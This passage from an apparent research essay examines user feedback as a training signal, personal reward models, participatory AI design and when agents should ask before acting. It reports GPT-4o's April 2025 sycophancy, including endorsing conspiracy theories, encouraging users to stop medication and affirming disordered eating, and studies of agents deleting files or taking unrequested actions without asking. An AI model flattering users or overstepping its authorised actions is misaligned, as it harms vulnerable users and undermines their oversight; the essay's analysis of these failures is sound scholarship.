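| On a stronger model's new answers, written without the user's remark | 6.38, 5.77 | 28.0, 51.7 |
| On a stronger model's new answers, written with the user's remark | 6.86, 6.32 | 23.4, 31.8 |

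Using the user's remark improved results on short questions but worsened them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer questions already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They conclude that such feedback is a noisy signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute this and blame the way researchers measure success. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and planted an error in each in four different ways. One way was to delete a crucial detail, much as the note-writer did. A large model and a small one then tried to improve the 2,000 spoiled answers with different amounts of help. The researchers tested the two intermediate levels of help on a smaller sample:

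| What the model was told | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for the small model, 42.7% with no help and 77.9% with full help, but the pattern is the same. A thumbs-down corresponds roughly to the second row, the doctor's message to the third and a finished requirement to the fourth. Each step from a bare rating towards a requirement gave the model more useful information.

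On 1,000 real remarks from users, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. A strong model then judged which version was better in the cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected version in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. It could also declare a tie, which counted as a mistake. In the planted-error data, revisions made without feedback changed the style more often than the substance, and the judge seemed to favour such changes. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that users' remarks were making the answers worse.

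The results with planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what the error was. The results with real remarks are weaker. A model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). An answer also counted as fixed when it addressed the remark, which favors the version written with access to the remark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models. Their study shows that a remark helps a model repair the specific answer it is given, while Liu and colleagues' weaker results concern whether the lesson carries over to other people's questions.

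Many remarks apply only to the person who made them and should not carry over to other users. Before the experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out these remarks, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. The filter removed slightly more than half of the remarks.

### A reward model for one person

Feedback that is wrong for everyone else may be exactly right for training a personal assistant. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a reward model for each user from a guided conversation. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid that it shared with other agents, and judged whether it was behaving respectfully. The conversation had four steps:

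1. The system shows a varied set of examples, and the person says whether each is respectful and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The person responds, and can revise their earlier answers.
3. The system finds the new example it is least sure about and asks the person to explain their view of it.
4. The language model receives the whole conversation and judges further examples on the person's behalf.

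For the third step, the system calculates its uncertainty from the probabilities p₁ and p₀ that it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful":

$$U = 1-|p_1-p_0|$$

If the two probabilities are equal, U is 1 and the person's answer would be especially informative.

People meant quite different things by respect. They used 12 features in total, such as staying in one's own orchard or collecting rubbish before apples, and only one pair of participants used the same set. The personal reward models matched their users' judgements 68% of the time, after an adjustment for the uneven mix of answers. A version that collected explanations without the second step reached 59%. A conventional model trained on everyone's judgements together reached 48%, about the same as guessing.

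In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The guided conversation again did better than the version without reflection, at 65% against 53%. But people agreed with one another more on this subject, and a conventional model trained on 30 of a person's choices reached 79%, so a developer with enough examples may not need the conversation.

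The second step may also have changed the opinions it was meant to record. Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions, and they all labelled the test examples after the conversation, so a model given the conversation would naturally predict those labels better. Blair and colleagues see the revisions as people working out what they think. They tested only the judgements of GPT-3.5, an old model, and did not train an agent on them, so nobody knows whether a reward model based on such judgements would hold up better than the graders that failed in Ye and Benton's experiments.

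### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company adds a simple user signal to a complicated objective. In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

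Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a weighted sum, adding a term reduces the relative influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same. Users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers, so the new term based on them probably rewarded the flattery that the main signal had been limiting.

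OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The model generally did well on the standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look specifically for flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of the release tests measured either. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than a few experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

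Users soon noticed the change, and according to Dai and colleagues, they complained online that the new version was annoying, promised more than it delivered, encouraged users to stop taking their medication, and endorsed conspiracy theories. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's run-time instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

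In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to change its release process by testing for flattery, considering trials with volunteers before some releases, and holding back a model over problems with its behaviour even if users' ratings looked good.

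It is unclear how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It did not make a similar claim about a thumbs-up, and Liu and colleagues' findings about praise give a reason to treat the two differently.

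A thumbs-up shows that a person liked a response when they read it, before they had acted on it. An account of a failure also covers what happened afterwards, so it can include consequences that the person couldn't see at the time. Someone could give a thumbs-up to a response that encouraged them to stop taking a medicine and, a month later, describe that response as the start of a relapse. The developer could learn what to test for only from the later account. In April 2025, approval from users in the trial helped get the update released, and users' complaints then helped get it withdrawn.

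Complaints have their own bias, as Dai and colleagues point out. Flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots, so it spread quickly on social media. A fault that affected a few patients taking one drug would not have spread that way.

The developer of the note-writer gets approval in the moment every time a doctor signs a draft without editing it. If signatures were the reward, the doctor who signed the short draft nine times out of ten would have taught the software to leave out her schedules. Her signatures are still useful for questions such as which layout she finds easier to read. But if the reward were a weighted sum of signatures and compliance with the rule about reductions, a pleasant layout could make up for a missing dose. To prevent that, the developer could give no reward to a note that breaks the rule, and use the signatures only to choose among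 the notes that pass.

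## Should users' accounts decide the objective?

In the invented rubric for medical notes, changing two weights reversed which note training would favour. So far the developer has chosen those weights, after listening to the doctor. One argument for giving users more influence is that they know things the developer needs to know. Another is that people have a claim to a say in a system that affects them, however little they know about it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) calls reasons based on better results instrumental and reasons based on what is right normative. A project can appeal to both, but they have different implications when a complaint is mistaken. If the doctor overlooked a schedule that was in the note, the complaint has taught the developer little about the schedule, but the doctor may still deserve an answer.

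### The argument from knowledge

The argument has three premises:

1. People who use a system, or live with its results, notice some failures that nobody else notices.
2. An objective that ignores those failures will produce a worse system than one that takes them into account.
3. Developers can use people's accounts to correct the objective without introducing worse faults.

If all three are true, developers should let these accounts shape the objective.

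The first premise requires only that a failure exists, and one accurate account is enough to prove that. But the people who speak up are unrepresentative, like the doctor who wrote almost a third of the hospital comments, so their accounts are poor evidence of how common a failure is. This bias does harm later if the developer uses the number of complaints to set the weights.

Some accounts get a more decisive response than others. While complaints about ChatGPT's flattery were spreading on Twitter in April 2025, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that seemed to involve the chatbot. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, but Dai and colleagues saw no comparably decisive response to the crises. They accept that the crises were harder to address than a single faulty update, but they also suspect that separate personal stories were less persuasive as evidence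 of a pattern.

One objection to the second premise is that experts might serve users better than users' own accounts do. A pharmacist knows which drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, and a doctor who is tired of long notes may not be thinking about that. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add that taking part imposes an "epistemic burden", because people have to learn a good deal before they can question a technical decision. Their answer is that communities have local knowledge that technical experts lack. The pharmacist can judge how serious a missing schedule is, but could not have known that the software was dropping schedules at this clinic. So the premise still holds if users report the failures and experts help to rank them.

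The third premise is the weakest. People may want what harms them, and users have given above-average ratings to conversations that risked leaving them with false beliefs. Giving more weight to users' later accounts than to their approval in the moment reduces this danger, but the developer then decides which wishes to discount. The argument from knowledge therefore supports treating users' accounts as evidence, but a company could accept the whole argument, read every complaint carefully, and still make every decision alone.

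### The argument from standing

Dai and colleagues base their second argument on the consent of the governed, an idea they trace to the philosophers John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Most research on "democratic" AI, they say, concerns the design stage, where public votes on a chatbot's principles play the part of an election. But citizens also judge a government while it is in office. Set out in steps, the argument is:

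1. Whoever operates a consequential AI system has power over the people it affects, much as a government has power over citizens.
2. People subject to such power have a claim to a continuing say in it, including a way to withdraw their consent.
3. A vote before release can't provide that say, because people learn how a system treats them only once it is running.

So people should have a way to raise problems after release, and what they raise should affect what happens next.

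One objection to the comparison with government is that people can stop using a product, whereas few can leave their country. That is a good objection for some users, such as the doctors in the hospital study, who could choose whether to use the note-writer. Their patients had much less choice, and a homeless person can hardly opt out of the algorithm that ranks applicants for housing. The comparison is strongest for people who never chose the system, many of whom aren't its users.

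This is awkward for any scheme built on users' accounts. Dai and colleagues would let non-users report too, but that does little for a patient who never sees the note. A researcher on a social welfare project told Delgado and colleagues that children had a stake in the system but no say, because the law treats them as incapable of deciding. Birhane and colleagues observe that when organisers invite the public, they typically miss the worst-off, including people with low literacy, little time or the wrong networks. Unrepresentative speakers are a more serious problem here than in the argument from knowledge, because everyone else loses their say if a vocal minority sets the objective.

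For the second premise, the worry about harmful wishes becomes a question about freedom. People are usually entitled to make their own mistakes, so perhaps a user who enjoys flattery should have it, but a shared training objective applies to everybody. Rewarding flattery because some users like it also changes the chatbot for people whom flattery would harm, and they have the same claim to a say.

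Birhane and colleagues object more fundamentally that a consultation run by a private company can't stand in for democratic politics. In a democracy, decision-makers answer to citizens, who hold rights against them, but a company's consultation gives participants no such rights. They argue that laws and elected institutions should therefore settle matters of serious public concern. That seems right for whether a hospital may record patients without asking, but less convincing for how much detail belongs in a note, which no legislature will debate. For such details, a law could instead require companies to run a reporting channel and respond to the reports they receive.

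Even then, a reporting channel would give people less than the argument implies. Consent means little unless people can withhold it, and they cannot withdraw it by filling in a form that the company is free to ignore. The framework that Dai and colleagues propose lets people be heard, but they have power only where someone else, such as a court or a large customer, can make the developer act.

### What critics of participation would count as influence

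Several groups of researchers think that much of what companies call participation gives participants no more power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People already work for AI companies when they solve a reCAPTCHA puzzle or correct a system's errors, usually without pay and often without knowing it. On this view, a doctor who edits an AI system's drafts is doing unpaid work to improve somebody else's product. Consultation tends to be brief, and the experts may ignore what they hear. Justice would require long partnerships, which they think fit badly with an industry that makes its money by spreading one product across many settings. They doubt that companies can make products that are just under those conditions.

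Birhane and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, draw a warning from British colonial governments in Africa, which ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the appearance of local participation. They see a similar risk when volunteers build translation data for African languages and companies turn the results into products that bring little benefit to the communities that speak those languages. They also point out that better performance doesn't help people the system is meant to target, such as refugees who help make a surveillance camera more accurate.

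Delgado and colleagues measured how much participants could decide in 80 research projects that described their methods as participatory. All 80 let people influence the user interface. Only eight let them contribute to choices such as the type of model, the objective or the threshold for a decision, and none let them rule out AI. The last result is partly due to selection, because the researchers included only projects that designed an AI system and so left out any community that had refused one at the start. Selection does not as easily explain why so few projects let participants help choose the objective. In interviews, 12 researchers and practitioners said they wanted to do more but were limited by deadlines, budgets and management targets. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours, which was still better than nothing.

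In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that public participation in shaping the general-purpose models behind chatbots has a "participatory ceiling", because companies have little incentive to share control and a model meant for every purpose gives people nothing specific to decide about. A teacher can say much more about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom than about whether being respectful matters more than conveying clear intentions. They class the pairwise ratings behind reward models as consultation, because developers set the goals and raters only compare responses. They consider the public vote on Claude's principles slightly more participatory, but its participants had no guarantee of how their input would affect the finished model.

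Suresh and colleagues would therefore move more of the decisions closer to where people use the system. In one of their invented examples, medical note-writing software, patient organisations would pool recordings of different dialects and decide which risks to check for. Patients and staff at each clinic would then decide whether to use the software. This approach would work well for the missing schedule, but it would have done little about ChatGPT's flattery, which came from the general model. The researchers concede that adapted models inherit the limitations of the model they are built on.

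*Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviewed 26 articles and found that justice-oriented participation was still more an ambition than a practice. Many proposed theories or frameworks, and only four reported an equal partnership between researchers and communities. Because all 26 mentioned justice in their abstracts, researchers in the field as a whole probably share power even less often. However, the review could not include community projects that never publish in academic venues.

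The critics set different tests for real influence. The last column applies each to the note-writer:

| Critics | What would count as real influence | What it could mean for the note-writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sloane and colleagues | Consent and pay for the work people do, and lasting partnerships with shared knowledge | Doctors can refuse to let the company train on their edits, or charge for them |
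| Birhane and colleagues | Participants gain power and benefit from the result | Patients help to decide what the software is for |
| Delgado and colleagues | Decisions about the design and about how to run the process | Doctors and patients set the rubric's weights and the method for settling disputes |
| Suresh and colleagues | Power over a particular field or application, including refusal | A clinic's patients and staff can turn the software down |
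| Lupetti and colleagues | Long-term alliances with community groups | A patients' group keeps its role after the project's funding ends |

Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should reach the top of their scale, where participants own the process. There is little evidence that such ownership leads to better systems. Birhane and colleagues say the benefits, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure. The critics' case therefore rests mainly on who has standing to decide, and a developer who cares only about better notes could reasonably find it unpersuasive.

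### Why developers might keep the final decision

Developers can offer several reasons for keeping control of the objective. When users want opposite things from one model, somebody has to choose. The developer can also see risks that no single user can, as OpenAI argued when it refused to allow political messages tailored to individuals. Some evidence, such as details of an unrepaired security flaw, is too dangerous to publish. If complaints changed the objective automatically, an organised group could rewrite it by sending enough complaints.

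Perhaps the best reason to let developers decide the objective is that a company that has to answer for the harm its product does needs the power to prevent it. But this applies only if the company does have to answer. Suresh and colleagues note that large technology firms have stressed that they are not liable for what individuals do with their products, and a firm that denies responsibility for the harm has a weaker claim to the decision. The researchers accept that developers' expertise deserves respect, but they object to developers alone deciding what the public's views mean.

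A developer could keep a veto for any of these reasons and still publish what people asked for, what it did and why, withholding only the details that would help an attacker. Users could then at least see when the developer had overruled them, and dispute the decision.

Few Americans seem to trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. In a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, which YouGov carried out online in late 2025 and Anthropic (2026) published, only 15% said they did, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%. When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% of respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices.

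Anthropic reports no figure for trust in users or the general public, so the 15% does not show support for giving users authority over AI. Someone who distrusts AI companies may want regulators, courts or experts to decide, and 71% wanted the government involved. The question also concerned AI in general, so a person could answer no and still be happy for a company to choose the default length of a medical note.

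The survey gives better support for listening to people who aren't users. In it, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. A company that asked only its customers would have underestimated the concern. Anthropic concludes that AI companies should not set the technology's direction alone, and it has proposed that governments be able to block or recall dangerous systems. Such a power would limit a company's authority without giving any of it to users.

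### When some users want more questions and others want fewer

Users of AI agents disagree about when an agent should stop and ask. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues classified, 276 passages described an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 described an agent asking when it should have carried on. An agent with perfect judgement could satisfy both groups, but real agents can't always tell which steps matter, and the same step can matter to one user and not to another.

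Suppose an agent is about to delete a file. Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want this, L the time the mistake would cost, q the chance that the user would refuse if asked, and c the time it takes to answer. Asking is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,L>c$$

Say that p is 1%, q is 60% and answering takes 15 seconds. A user with backups would lose five minutes, so asking saves 0.01 × 0.6 × 5 minutes on average, or about two seconds. A user without backups would lose ten hours, so asking saves 3.6 minutes on average. Both users are right about their own case, because asking saves the first less time than answering takes and saves the second much more.

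**A majority rule** would make the agent ask more questions, since 77% of these complaints are about it asking too few. But people are more likely to report a deleted project than a needless pop-up, so complaint counts may not reflect what most users want. Voting would avoid that problem, but it would still treat a loss of 15 seconds and a loss of ten hours as equal. If most users kept backups and voted for fewer questions, the minority without backups would lose their work.

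**A personal setting** lets each user choose, and some evidence suggests that people would value this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults on 45 scenarios and found that their willingness to delegate varied greatly with the task. It recommends separate controls for how much an agent does and how much authority it has. Users have to set up these controls themselves, and they bear the consequences of setting them badly.

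That drawback may be considerable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them outside the task. One group approved or refused each action, and a second relied on a model to review them. A third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

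The people who set their own rules had the least protection. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the model did. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they often said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

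These totals imply that about 60% of the unrequested actions got through under personal rules, which is the figure used for q, and about 40% got through when people judged each one. However, nobody had real money or files at stake, and some people may have approved an extra action because they liked it. The study is therefore weak evidence that people choose what harms them, but better evidence that a settings page doesn't protect people just because they filled it in themselves.

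**A fixed default** might have every agent ask before it spends money, deletes something permanently or contacts another person, and otherwise carry on. Users would have nothing to set up, but people with unusual needs would get too many questions or too few, and the developer would have to guess where to draw the line. More questions also don't guarantee more careful oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. In the formula, an agent that asks too often lowers q for the questions that matter.

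Personal settings also ignore the agent's effects on other people. Suppose the user with backups shares a folder with a colleague whose files aren't backed up. If the agent deletes the colleague's work, the colleague loses ten hours, but the user's own calculation still comes to two seconds, so the user will sensibly switch the agent's questions off. The argument from standing implies that the colleague should have a say in that setting. A developer could respect this by setting a minimum level of questioning for actions that affect other people and letting users adjust the rest.

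Making deletion reversible would be an easier remedy for files, though nobody asks for it in either kind of complaint. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether they could undo an action. If the agent moved deleted files to a folder from which anyone could recover them for a month, L would be smaller for both the user and the colleague, and most of the questions would be unnecessary. An agent can't take back an email or a published post in the same way, so the minimum would still have to apply to those actions, even for users who find it annoying.
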